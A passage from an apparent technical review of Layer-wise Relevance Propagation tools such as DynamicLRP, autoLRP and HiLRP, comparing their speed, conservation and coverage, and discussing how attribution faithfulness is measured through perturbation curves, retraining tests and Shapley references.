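|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 21.8 | 2.3 GB |
| VGG16 | Zennit | 29.4 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG16 | Gradient (saliency) | 156.8 | 0.89 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 9.7 | 1.6 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 6.0 | 0.96 GB |
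| ViT-B/16 | Gradient times input | 59.9 | 2.1 GB |

DynamicLRP was about a quarter slower than Zennit on VGG16 and about 60% faster than AttnLRP on the vision transformer. It used roughly 65% more memory than the specialised tool in both cases. Lee and Millan Arias say it probably used more on the transformer because DynamicLRP needs the complete computation graph, while AttnLRP's software keeps only the parts that its rules use. DynamicLRP's faithfulness scores were similar to those of the specialised tools.

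Both plain gradient methods were six to seven times faster than DynamicLRP. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes how the time grows with the size of the graph and ignores constant factors. Part of the gap on the transformer probably comes from the gamma rule, which requires extra computation with adjusted weights in each linear layer. A user who is satisfied with CP-LRP can avoid most of this extra time.

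### Earlier rules for single operations

In an abstract for ICLR 2026, Lee and Millan Arias call DynamicLRP "the first truly model-agnostic LRP solution", but several parts of the idea are older.

The short TensorFlow override by Ancona and colleagues already worked on individual operations. It replaced the derivative of each activation function wherever that function occurred in the graph, so users could apply the epsilon rule without writing custom layers. Its theory covered fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, but not networks that multiply two computed quantities, such as LSTMs and transformers.

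DeepSHAP, a method in the SHAP library, extended this approach to many more operations. According to SHAP's documentation, it approximates Shapley values by comparing an input with a set of background examples. The file for its TensorFlow version, *deep_tf.py*, credits Ancona and colleagues for the implementation strategy and contains a table of 52 operation types, each with a function that determines how to pass attribution backward.

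Additions, sums and means keep their ordinary gradients in this table. For an activation function, DeepSHAP divides the change in the output by the change in the input, both measured from the background example. For a product of two computed quantities, it changes one factor at a time, in both orders, and averages the effects.

Suppose the factors are 1 and 2 in the background example, and 3 and 4 in the actual input. The product rises from 2 to 12. Raising the first factor from 1 to 3 adds 4 if the second factor is 2, and 8 if it is 4, so the first factor receives the average, 6. The second factor receives 4 by the same reasoning, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 10. With a background of zero, each factor would receive 6 of the 12, as under AttnLRP's equal split.

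SHAP, for example, breaks the softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division, then applies its existing rules to each operation. It also checks that the final attributions match the change in the model's output to within 0.01. If they don't, it stops with an error that gives an unsupported operation as a possible cause.

DeepSHAP needs nothing like the Promise System, because its addition rule doesn't use the operands and its code can read the inputs and outputs of other operations directly from TensorFlow. So the difficulty that DynamicLRP solves arises partly because PyTorch stores only some intermediate values, and partly because DynamicLRP's chosen addition rule uses absolute values.

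DeepSHAP is distinct from LRP because its attributions depend on background examples, but the two methods overlap. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP builds on, gives the same attributions as the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$ when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and each activation function outputs zero for an input of zero.

A list of operations can also become outdated. According to a proposed fix for SHAP on GitHub, TensorFlow 2 seemed to have introduced a couple more operations, which someone had to add to the table. Adding them is still much less work than writing a new file for each family of models.

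The closest predecessor for LRP itself is the older version of LXT, which its developers used for the original AttnLRP paper in 2024, according to LXT's package page. LXT documents separate replacements for addition, elementwise multiplication, matrix multiplication, the softmax and linear layers. Users could write these into a model by hand or have PyTorch's tracing tool, torch.fx, insert them automatically. The tool ran the model's code on a dummy input and, for example, swapped each ordinary addition for LXT's version.

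Rules for single operations in transformers therefore existed before DynamicLRP. Its main advances are that it works from the recorded graph instead of changing the model's code, can recover values missing from that graph, and handles many kinds of model with the same software. The claim to be first is defensible for this combination, but would be too broad for operation-level attribution in general.

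### Saving the operands in advance

autoLRP, a PyTorch package that Waleed Alasad released in 2026, also explains models without changes to their code, but it has a simpler way to obtain missing operands. The user wraps the input in a special tensor before running the model. During the forward pass, the package substitutes its own versions of a few operations, which save the values that the LRP rules will need. It also writes out fused attention as a series of ordinary operations.

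In the residual example, the addition would already have (3, −1) and (1, 3) stored when the backward pass began. The program wouldn't have to search for any values, so the deadlock couldn't happen.

Saving operands uses memory, but the Promise System has no clear advantage in the worst case, since each promise also holds the operands it recovers. The methods differ more clearly in when the user must decide to explain a run, because DynamicLRP can start from a graph that PyTorch has already recorded, whereas autoLRP must be in place before the model runs. This hardly matters if the user can run the model again.

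After the forward pass, autoLRP orders the graph's nodes and looks for information about their roles, such as which factor in an attention product contains the softmax weights. It then chooses one rule per node, using the node's role if it has found one and the type of operation otherwise. The rules run in a single backward pass as functions that convert each incoming gradient into relevance, and they leave the model's own gradients unchanged.

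CP-LRP and AttnLRP propagate relevance differently through the same multiplication. CP-LRP sends all the relevance to the values, so the software needs the role labels to identify which factor holds the values and which holds the weights. Users of autoLRP can switch between the two methods by changing the preset. Attention also needed special treatment in DynamicLRP's vision transformer test, where Lee and Millan Arias sent relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention module and skipped the softmax.

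autoLRP is also strict about missing rules. It stops with an error if no rule applies to a node, or if the user selects a rule that doesn't fit the operation. This is safer than Zennit's practice of leaving the ordinary gradient in place.

The project provides examples for VGG-16, ViT-B/16, GPT-2 and BERT, but no measurements of speed, coverage or faithfulness, so it is unclear how the approach compares with DynamicLRP. Role labels also work only for patterns the software is programmed to recognise, so an LSTM's gates, for instance, would need their own label.

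## What architecture-agnostic can mean, and where it fails

DynamicLRP has a rule for almost every operation in 15 very different models, and autoLRP explains models without changes to their code. Their developers call both tools model-agnostic. That description could mean any of four things:

1. Coverage: the method runs on any model.
2. Conservation: the relevance adds up to the explained output on any model.
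3. Implementation invariance: two models that compute the same function get the same attributions.
4. Faithfulness without tuning: the attributions reflect what the output depends on, with no settings chosen for the model.

A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. Gradient times input runs on any differentiable model and is implementation invariant, but for the product of 3 and 4 it assigns a total relevance of 24, when the output is 12. Dividing relevance equally among the inputs of every operation conserves it on any model but does not explain the model's output.

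The case for operation-level rules assumes that models use only a few kinds of operation, that each operation has one right rule, and that combining valid rules for the parts gives a valid rule for the whole model. Lee and Millan Arias mainly address the first assumption, but all three are needed to conclude that having a rule for every operation makes the attributions trustworthy.

### Are there only a few operations?

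Lee and Millan Arias say that the mathematical and shape-changing operations in neural networks form a bounded, well-defined set. Their counts support this, since no model they tested used more than 26 types.

The main complication is fusion. Library developers often combine several operations into one kernel, a single routine that runs faster on a GPU and appears in the graph as one node. DynamicLRP's list already has entries for some fused operations, such as layer normalisation, but not for RMSNorm, so a fused RMSNorm kernel would need a new entry.

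DynamicLRP can break a fused operation into parts, but a developer has to write that expansion for each kernel, because the graph records the kernel's name and stored tensors but not its formula. For example, Gu and Dao's fast implementation of Mamba runs the whole recurrence in a custom GPU operation. DynamicLRP's list of supported operations doesn't include it, so the Mamba-130M test presumably used a slower version that runs the recurrence as ordinary multiplications and additions.

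The set of operations is therefore open-ended, but it grows slowly, and the formulas of popular kernels are public. Operation-level software comes closer to meeting the coverage standard than any of the other three.

### Does each operation have one right rule?

A computation graph shows that a node is a matrix multiplication, but the right rule depends on what the two factors are. In a linear layer, one factor is a fixed weight matrix, and all the relevance should go to the other. Software can detect this case easily because the weights are a parameter. In attention, both factors depend on the input. CP-LRP treats the value readout $AV$ and the query-key product $QK^\top$ differently, so autoLRP labels the factor that holds the softmax weights. This label describes a pattern of several nodes, so it is closer to a small module than to a single operation.

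DynamicLRP leaves more of the decision to the user. Lee and Millan Arias tested it on three transformers and treated attention differently in each. They switched AttnLRP's rules on for Flan-T5, left them off for RoBERTa and skipped the softmax in the vision transformer ViT-B/16. These choices required model-specific settings but no model-specific code.

They also set $\gamma$ by hand on the vision transformer, to 130 for convolutions and 0.001 for linear layers, which produces almost opposite rules. For the test neuron with inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and relevance 2, $\gamma = 130$ gives messages of about 2 and 0, as under the z-plus rule. Setting $\gamma = 0.001$ gives about 3 and −1, as under the plain rule.

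The model's only convolution cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and applies the same linear map to each. A programmer could get identical outputs by flattening the patches and using a linear layer, but a tool that assigns $\gamma$ by operation type would then switch from 130 to 0.001.

Additions have a similar problem. The test neuron's sum can appear in the graph as one matrix multiplication or as an addition of 3 and −1. The plain rule for the multiplication assigns relevances of 3 and −1, whereas DynamicLRP's addition rule, which splits relevance in proportion to absolute size, assigns 1.5 and 0.5. The second input therefore counts against the output under the first rule but for it under the second.

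### Normalisation without a normalisation node

Many implementations of RMSNorm appear in the computation graph as several separate operations. They square the features, average the squares, take the reciprocal of the square root and multiply the features by the result. Each operation has its own propagation rule, but the graph doesn't label the group as a normalisation.

In the earlier example, the features 7 and 1 have a root mean square of 5, and the second output is 0.2. To explain that output, the usual normalisation rule holds the 5 constant and gives all the relevance to the second feature. A library might instead split relevance equally between the factors of a product, pass it unchanged through operations with one input, and divide it among the terms of an average in proportion to their size. The second feature then gets 0.1 directly, and the other 0.1 goes to the reciprocal of the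 root mean square. The library passes that 0.1 back to the squares, 49 and 1, so the first feature gets 98% of it.

| Treatment | First feature (7) | Second feature (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation rule | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Separate rules for each operation | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | −0.196 | 0.196 | 0 |

The separate rules give almost half the relevance to the first feature, even though it reduced the output by increasing the divisor. A conservation check would not detect this error, because the rules conserve relevance exactly. To apply the normalisation rule, the software would have to recognise the whole pattern, as autoLRP recognises softmax weights.

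### Do valid rules make a valid whole?

If every operation passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, the total relevance is conserved from the output to the input, however the operations are arranged.

Implementation invariance doesn't carry over in the same way. You et al. show this with the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the input $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output and its relevance are 24. A program can start by multiplying the first two numbers or the last two. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so each input's share depends on how many multiplications lie between it and the output.

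| Method | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split on $(x_1 x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split on $x_1(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both equal splits conserve the output. The effect grows with the number of factors. If a program multiplies ten numbers one at a time, the last number receives half the relevance and the first two receive 1/512 each.

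Ordinary gradients avoid the problem because the chain rule gives the same derivative for either grouping. Halving those derivatives restores conservation but makes the result depend on the grouping again. Dividing relevance in proportion to the logarithms of the factors gives about 5.2, 8.3 and 10.5 for both groupings, but this rule diverges as the product approaches 1 and needs an extra convention for negative numbers. Shapley values with a zero baseline give 8 to each factor, but an LRP rule can reproduce that only if it treats the three-way product as one unit.

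The same regrouping is possible in linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are then equal, and designers can choose whichever is faster. Let $q$, $k$ and $v$ be the gradient-times-input attributions that reach the input through the queries, keys and values respectively. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, AttnLRP's equal split gives

$$R_{(QK^\top)V} = \tfrac14 q + \tfrac14 k + \tfrac12 v, \qquad R_{Q(K^\top V)} = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac14 k + \tfrac14 v$$

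Changing the order of multiplication to save time doubles the queries' share of the relevance and halves the values' share. Treating both the queries and the keys as constants would assign all the relevance to the values in either order, but the software would have to identify which tensors are the queries and keys.

You et al. tested this on handwritten digits. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and treated each pixel as a token, giving a sequence of 196 tokens. Their networks had query, key and value projections, two matrix multiplications and a linear output layer. The two versions shared weights, classified 85% of digits correctly, and differed only in the order of multiplication.

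The AttnLRP attributions for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for both versions, as did leave-one-out, which sets one pixel at a time to zero. Although both methods were invariant, their attributions had a correlation of −0.37 with each other. The AttnLRP attributions for the two versions had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

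The model was small, and in a standard transformer these multiplications can't be regrouped because the softmax comes between them. The experiment shows that the dependence exists on real images, but not how large it is in a typical language model.

One could defend LRP's dependence on how a function is computed when two networks reach the same answer by substantially different routes, since LRP explains a computation and not just a function. This defense is much less convincing if the only difference is the order in which a program multiplies three matrices. You and colleagues suggest propagating relevance through a whole attention block at once, which would reduce the dependence by reintroducing modules.

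### HiLRP: four types of operation

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) also argue that models differ mainly in how they arrange a few basic operations. They sort operations by algebraic form rather than by their names in a graph. They target hierarchical vision transformers, which reduce an image's resolution as it passes through the network. Swin, for instance, restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values, and EfficientViT uses linear attention.

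HiLRP has four types of operation, each with its own rule:

| Type | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, convolutions | Gamma rule |
| Bilinear mixing | $QK^\top$, $AV$ | Hold one factor constant and send relevance through the other |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm, sigmoid gates | Hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting into windows, shifting, concatenating | Return relevance to where each number came from |

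This reduces several seemingly different layers to one case. Merging patches, shrinking the key and value grid, and cutting an image into patches all take a neighbourhood of tokens $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(n)}$, join them into one long vector, optionally normalise it, and apply a weight matrix:

$$y = W \phi\big(\mathrm{concat}(a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(n)})\big)$$

Swin's patch merging joins $n = 4$ tokens. This only reindexes their entries, the normalisation $\phi$ has its own rule, and $W$ is a linear map, so patch merging needs no new derivation.

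By Proposition 1 of the paper (closure under composition), a sequence of steps conserves relevance if each step does. The rules therefore conserve relevance in any new architecture built from the four types, and an operation outside them needs one additional rule, which doesn't affect the others. Nishankar and colleagues confirmed conservation to within $10^{-11}$ in high-precision tests of several kinds of attention. They also applied the rules, without needing new ones, to CrossViT, which has two branches that attend to each other, and to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

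The proposition assumes that every step conserves relevance exactly, but linear maps do so only approximately because of their biases and the stabilising constant. Small losses can accumulate. If each of 50 steps passed on 98% of its relevance, only 36% would reach the input.

The types also don't correspond to single operations. An elementwise product of two computed quantities could count as bilinear mixing or as gating, depending on its purpose. HiLRP's users assign a type to each module of a new model, which is much easier than deriving a rule but still requires understanding the module.

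For attention, HiLRP uses CP-LRP instead of AttnLRP's softmax rule. In an ablation, CP-LRP retained 0.82 of the relevance, while the softmax rule retained 0.29. However, the softmax rule located objects better on the standard vision transformer ViT-B, so Nishankar and colleagues gave up some localisation for better conservation.

### A guard against missed normalisations

If a normalisation layer keeps its ordinary gradient, the relevance passing back through it sums to zero for each token, but the program still produces a map. This can happen easily with timm, a library of pretrained image models, because some of its normalisation layers are variants of a standard class with their own forward computation, so a patch to the standard class doesn't affect them. HiLRP therefore patches each specific class and includes an audit that stops with an error if any normalisation layer runs without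 its rule.

The audit works on layers, so it would probably miss a normalisation written directly into the model's code. Nishankar and colleagues faced such a case with an image encoder trained without labels, when they explained the similarity between its outputs for two altered views of the same picture. They used cosine similarity, which doesn't change when either vector is rescaled, so the relevance would again sum to zero. They prevented this by explicitly holding the denominator constant.

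The conservation test compared HiLRP with a naive extension of AttnLRP that used the ordinary gradient wherever a rule was missing. Each ratio below is the relevance that reached the pixels divided by the explained logit, so 1 means exact conservation. Pointing is the fraction of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell on the labelled object.

| Model | Naive ratio | Naive pointing | HiLRP ratio | HiLRP pointing |
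|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The highest pixel in the naive maps fell on the right object surprisingly often, even when their relevance summed to zero. On Swin, the map with three times too much relevance scored slightly better on localisation than HiLRP's. A user who checked only localisation would have missed these errors in total relevance.

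Anyone adapting AttnLRP carefully would also patch every normalisation, so the zeros probably support the audit more than the four types. HiLRP's own ratios are also far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, the relevance assigned to the pixels adds up to only an eighth of the output. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only for the operations covered by their proofs, and attribute the loss to using the gamma rule where pixels enter the network and in early convolutions. But their formula for that rule preserves the total at any $\gamma$, apart from a tiny stabilising constant, so something else, such as biases, probably contributes.

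### Pointing, Shapley values and the remaining exceptions

The pointing benchmark compared HiLRP with 14 other methods. Grad-CAM, which weights a late feature map by its gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin and MaxViT but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, where HiLRP scored 0.97. HiLRP averaged 0.91 over the eight transformer models, and AttnLRP averaged 0.88. HiLRP's lowest score was 0.70, on the plain ViT-B, where AttnLRP scored 0.78. The objects in these photographs are mostly large and central, which makes high scores easier to get.

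Nishankar and colleagues also divided 50 images into segments, estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orderings, and measured the rank correlation with each method's scores:

| Model | HiLRP | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.528 | 0.515 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.417 | 0.077 | 0.321 | 0.281 |

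SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The uncertainty is about 0.06 either way, which is too large to tell whether HiLRP or Grad-CAM does better on Swin or PVT, but the gap on EfficientViT is clear. This is good evidence that HiLRP works on a wider range of models than Grad-CAM. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it doesn't show that HiLRP is better than AttnLRP.

Some models fall outside the four types. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the entire feature map, so every location depends on every other. Holding the mean constant, as HiLRP does for LayerNorm, made localisation worse without improving conservation, and Nishankar and colleagues did not resolve the problem. This is stronger evidence against a single right rule than the ambiguous products are, because the layer is clearly a normalisation and the normalisation rule still didn't work.

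They also say that the recurrence in state-space models would need a fifth rule, but that depends on how finely the designer divides the computation into basic operations. Written out step by step, Mamba's recurrence consists of multiplications and additions, and MambaLRP conserves relevance there by holding the selection parameters constant. HiLRP already allows one factor of a product to be constant, so its existing rules might be enough for the unrolled recurrence. A fifth rule is necessary if the whole recurrence counts as one operation.

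### The settings that remain

HiLRP uses $\gamma = 0.25$ almost everywhere, but EfficientViT's deep stack of convolutions needs 0.05. On Swin and PVT, changing $\gamma$ alters the map's appearance but doesn't break conservation. On EfficientViT-B2 it also affects conservation, and relevance grows sharply as $\gamma$ approaches zero. Localisation depends on $\gamma$ in every model. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine its value, and suggest choosing it separately for each layer under a conservation constraint. That constraint would help on EfficientViT but wouldn't settle the choice on Swin, where every setting they tried conserved relevance.

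More complete coverage can't remove this kind of choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. It also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In LRP, many of these assumptions are in the propagation rules, and they matter just as much when the rules are written for smaller operations.

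A researcher could still test whether a method is faithful without tuning by fixing every rule and setting in advance, then applying them to architectures that weren't used to choose them. HiLRP comes fairly close to this with its nearly universal $\gamma$. DynamicLRP's vision transformer result relies on hand-set values of 130 and 0.001, so it mainly shows that the software can reproduce a well-tuned method.

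## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Researchers usually can't check this directly, because they don't know exactly what the output depends on, so they use indirect tests. Most of these tests change the input or the model and check whether the attribution agrees with the result. The score therefore depends partly on how the tester makes the change.

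### Properties that can pass for faithfulness

Conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, so even an equal split among all inputs satisfies it. Multiplying every score in a good attribution by ten breaks conservation but doesn't change how the inputs rank in importance.

Agreement with human judgement shows that an attribution is plausible, but not that it is faithful. For the model that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map highlights the tag, and a viewer who expects it to highlight the horse will call it wrong.

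Localisation tests have the same weakness, although they replace the viewer with an annotated outline or box. The pointing test described earlier checks only the highest-scoring pixel. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes another version, which keeps the pixels above a threshold and measures their overlap with the object. Both tests assume that the model relies on the object rather than its surroundings.

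These tests can also be very easy to pass. Nishankar and colleagues included a control that always highlights the centre, regardless of the image or the model. It beat every real attribution method on two standard localisation measures because most of the objects were large and central.

### Perturbation curves

The most common test of faithfulness sorts the features by relevance, replaces them one after another with a placeholder value and records the output at each step. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the curve of these outputs for pixels, where the test is called pixel flipping. If the most relevant features are replaced first (MoRF), the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. If the least relevant are replaced first (LeRF), the output should stay high, so a large area is good.

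Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias use three measures based on these areas. Let $M$ and $L$ be the areas under the MoRF and LeRF curves, and $B$ the area under a baseline curve. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = B - M, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = B - L$$

$$\text{ABPC} = L - M = (B - M) - (B - L)$$

The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) therefore equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency for any baseline. Higher values are better for ABPC and comprehensiveness, and lower values are better for sufficiency.

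Suppose a model scores a review by four words, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f = 4\max(a, b) + c - d$$

Words $a$ and $b$ are redundant, since either one is enough for the 4 points. The table gives the five outputs along each curve, from no words removed to all four removed. The area is the average of these outputs, and the baseline is 4, the output with all four words present.

| Ranking, most relevant first | MoRF outputs | LeRF outputs | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | ABPC |
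|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 4, 4, 0, −1, 0 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| a, c, b, d | 4, 4, 3, −1, 0 | 4, 5, 5, 4, 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| c, a, b, d | 4, 3, 3, −1, 0 | 4, 5, 5, 1, 0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Random (average) | 4, 4, 3.33, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 3.33, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

A random ranking scores 1.33 for comprehensiveness, half the best ranking's score, because removing words eventually lowers the output. In a real test on the image classifier VGG16, Lee and colleagues also found a high score for random order, 2.40, while the highest-scoring method reached only 2.87. ABPC is more informative because a random ranking scores about zero on it.

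No ranking is best on both curves, because the words $a$ and $b$ are redundant. To lower the output quickly, the tester has to remove both early, so they should rank first and second. To preserve the output, the tester needs to keep only one of them, and should remove the other before $c$. In a model that adds up its features' contributions, the same ranking is best on both curves.

Also, perturbation curves depend only on the order of the relevance scores. Scores of 2, 1.9, 1 and −1 give the same curves as scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1. A relevance map with the wrong total or the wrong signs can therefore still get the best possible result.

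### The filler for removed features

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to put something in place of the removed ones. Lee and colleagues use a blurred copy of the image. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five fillers:

- the average colour of the dataset
- the matching patch from another training image
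- a colour sampled from the same image
- simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels
- inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic content

They combined these with four patch sizes and two versions of the ResNet-50 classifier, which made 40 set-ups. In each, they ranked five attribution methods and a random order on 100 photographs. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings for MoRF and 23 for LeRF. For example, integrated gradients beat LRP and saliency on MoRF when the filler came from other training images, but ranked last of the three when a diffusion model generated it.

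Some fillers lower the model's confidence more than others, even when the regions they replace are chosen at random. Patches from another photograph don't match the rest of the image, so confidence falls quickly. Diffusion inpainting keeps the image realistic, so confidence falls more slowly. If the output is a probability and random removal gives an average area of 0.2 under the confidence curve, a perfect ranking can lower that area by at most 0.2 when the most relevant regions are removed first (MoRF), but can raise it by up to 0.8 when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). A destructive filler therefore leaves little room for MoRF to separate good methods from bad ones, and a gentle filler leaves little room for LeRF to do so.

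ABPC, which Blücher and colleagues call symmetric relevance gain, combines both margins, and its highest possible value is 1 for any filler. Using it reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved only neighbouring, low-ranked methods. This is a good reason to report ABPC instead of MoRF alone, though the stable ranking could still be wrong, since all 40 set-ups could share a bias.

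One such bias favours attributions that use the same filler as the test. Shapley values scored 0.47 when both the attribution and the test used simple inpainting, but 0.40 when the attribution used the average colour instead.

Perturbation scores also depend on the model. The two versions of ResNet-50 had the same architecture, but one was trained with heavily altered images and learned to ignore plain patches. Its confidence in the right class often stayed high under fillers that ruined the other version's output. A method can therefore get different scores on two models even if its attributions are equally good, so comparing scores across architectures is risky.

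Removing scattered pixels adds another distortion. According to *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the output falls partly because the filler isolates the remaining pixels, not only because information is missing. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports a related effect for integrated gradients, where the output fell by far the most steeply at first but then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, inputs in which small changes fool the network, and notes that LRP didn't run into them. A steep early fall may therefore reflect a weakness of the model rather than the evidence it normally uses.

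### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) so that the model could adapt to the filler that replaces removed features. The tester removes the highest-scoring features from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts as evidence of a better attribution. Many popular attribution methods did no better than removing features at random.

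Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that this result reflects how ROAR works more than how good the methods are. ROAR tests whether an attribution found all the information in the data that is useful for the task, but an attribution is meant to describe what one trained model used. Suppose a model relies only on word $a$, although word $b$ carries the same information. A faithful attribution assigns no relevance to $b$. When ROAR removes $a$ and retrains, the new model learns to use $b$, so accuracy stays high and the faithful attribution gets a bad score.

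Negative scores cause a similar problem, because features that count against a class remain in the image longest. A feature may count against "kite" because it fits another class even better, yet still help the new model recognise a kite once the stronger evidence has been removed. Parts of the kite can also have negative scores if the attribution explains a probability. For example, a patch that adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 2 to the logit for every other class lowers the probability of "kite".

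Cai and colleagues demonstrated the effect with integrated gradients by keeping only 10% of the features in each image. A model retrained on the highest-scoring features was over 20% more accurate than one retrained on the lowest-scoring features, so the attributions had identified useful evidence. When they removed features by absolute score instead, accuracy fell to 6% below the result for random removal, as a good attribution should cause under ROAR.

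ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since it requires attributions for the whole training set and several rounds of training. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top features and retraining only the final layer. This leaves most of the original model unchanged and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, is about 100 times faster than full retraining. However, the new final layer can still learn to use information that the old one did not use.

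### Leave-one-out and Shapley values as references

Some tests compare the attribution with leave-one-out scores or Shapley values, which the tester can calculate from the model's outputs alone. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the effect of adding it to each possible set of other features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n - s - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

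Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a set of $s$ features that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Leave-one-out is the single term in which $S$ contains every feature except $i$.

The two references give different scores when features are redundant. In the review example, removing either $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing because the other word is still there, so leave-one-out gives both words zero. The Shapley calculation also includes cases without $b$. In half of all possible orders, $a$ is added before $b$ and contributes 4, and in the other half it contributes nothing, so its Shapley value is 2.

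| Word | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| d | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 4 |

Features that only have an effect together produce the opposite pattern. In the earlier product of 3 and 4, leave-one-out gives each factor 12, while the Shapley value gives each 6. An attribution that agrees poorly with leave-one-out may therefore be unfaithful, or the input may just contain redundant evidence, which is common in ordinary text.

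Shapley values aren't a neutral standard either, because someone must choose values to replace the absent features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes two versions. The interventional version fills in reference values regardless of the features that are present, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given those features. The two versions agree only if the features are independent.

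Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$ in the data. The interventional version gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the conditional version gives half to $x_2$ because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The interventional version is the better test of faithfulness to the model here, but it requires running the model on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which never occur in the data.

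### Faithfulness Correlation on robust models

Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of features and computes the correlation, across groups, between the summed attribution and the change in output. Redundancy affects this measure too. In the review example, the Shapley values of $a$ and $c$ add up to 3, but removing both lowers the output by only 1.

Nishankar and colleagues calculated Faithfulness Correlation for 118 combinations of an image model and an attribution method. The averages ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for individual images typically had a standard deviation of 0.23. Methods that located objects accurately scored no better than those that didn't. Nishankar and colleagues explain that masking barely changes these models' outputs, and conclude that the measure can't distinguish between the methods.

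The metric clearly can't be used to judge a single map. The case against the averages is weaker, because 0.23 is the standard deviation between images, not the uncertainty of an average. With 100 images per combination, the standard error would be only about 0.023, so some of the differences between averages may be real. They would still be too small to matter much, since a correlation of 0.085 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the output changes.

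The failure also may not affect every perturbation test on these models, since the comparison with Shapley values for image segments did distinguish some methods from others.

### Answer spans in question answering

In extractive question answering, the model answers by selecting a span of the given text, so a simple test is whether the most relevant token lies inside the answer. Lee and colleagues ignore the question's tokens, then check whether the most relevant remaining token lies in the correct span and whether it lies in the span the model chose.

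The first comparison mixes attribution quality with task accuracy. Suppose a model chooses the right span in 80% of cases and an entirely different one in the rest. An attribution that always points to the model's choice would score only 80% against the correct spans, and a better attribution method couldn't raise that score. When the model is wrong, an attribution scores higher if it points to the correct span, which the model didn't select.

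Comparing relevance with the model's chosen span avoids this problem, but it makes the test too easy. A program that always returned the first token of the chosen span would score 100% without looking inside the model. The test checks whether relevance reaches the selected words, but not whether it identifies why the model selected them. The evidence for the model's choice is often in the question or nearby context, which the test ignores or counts as a miss.

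### Randomised weights and the rank-one result

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that changes the model instead of the input. The tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the first, and compares the attribution maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the randomised layers had learned.

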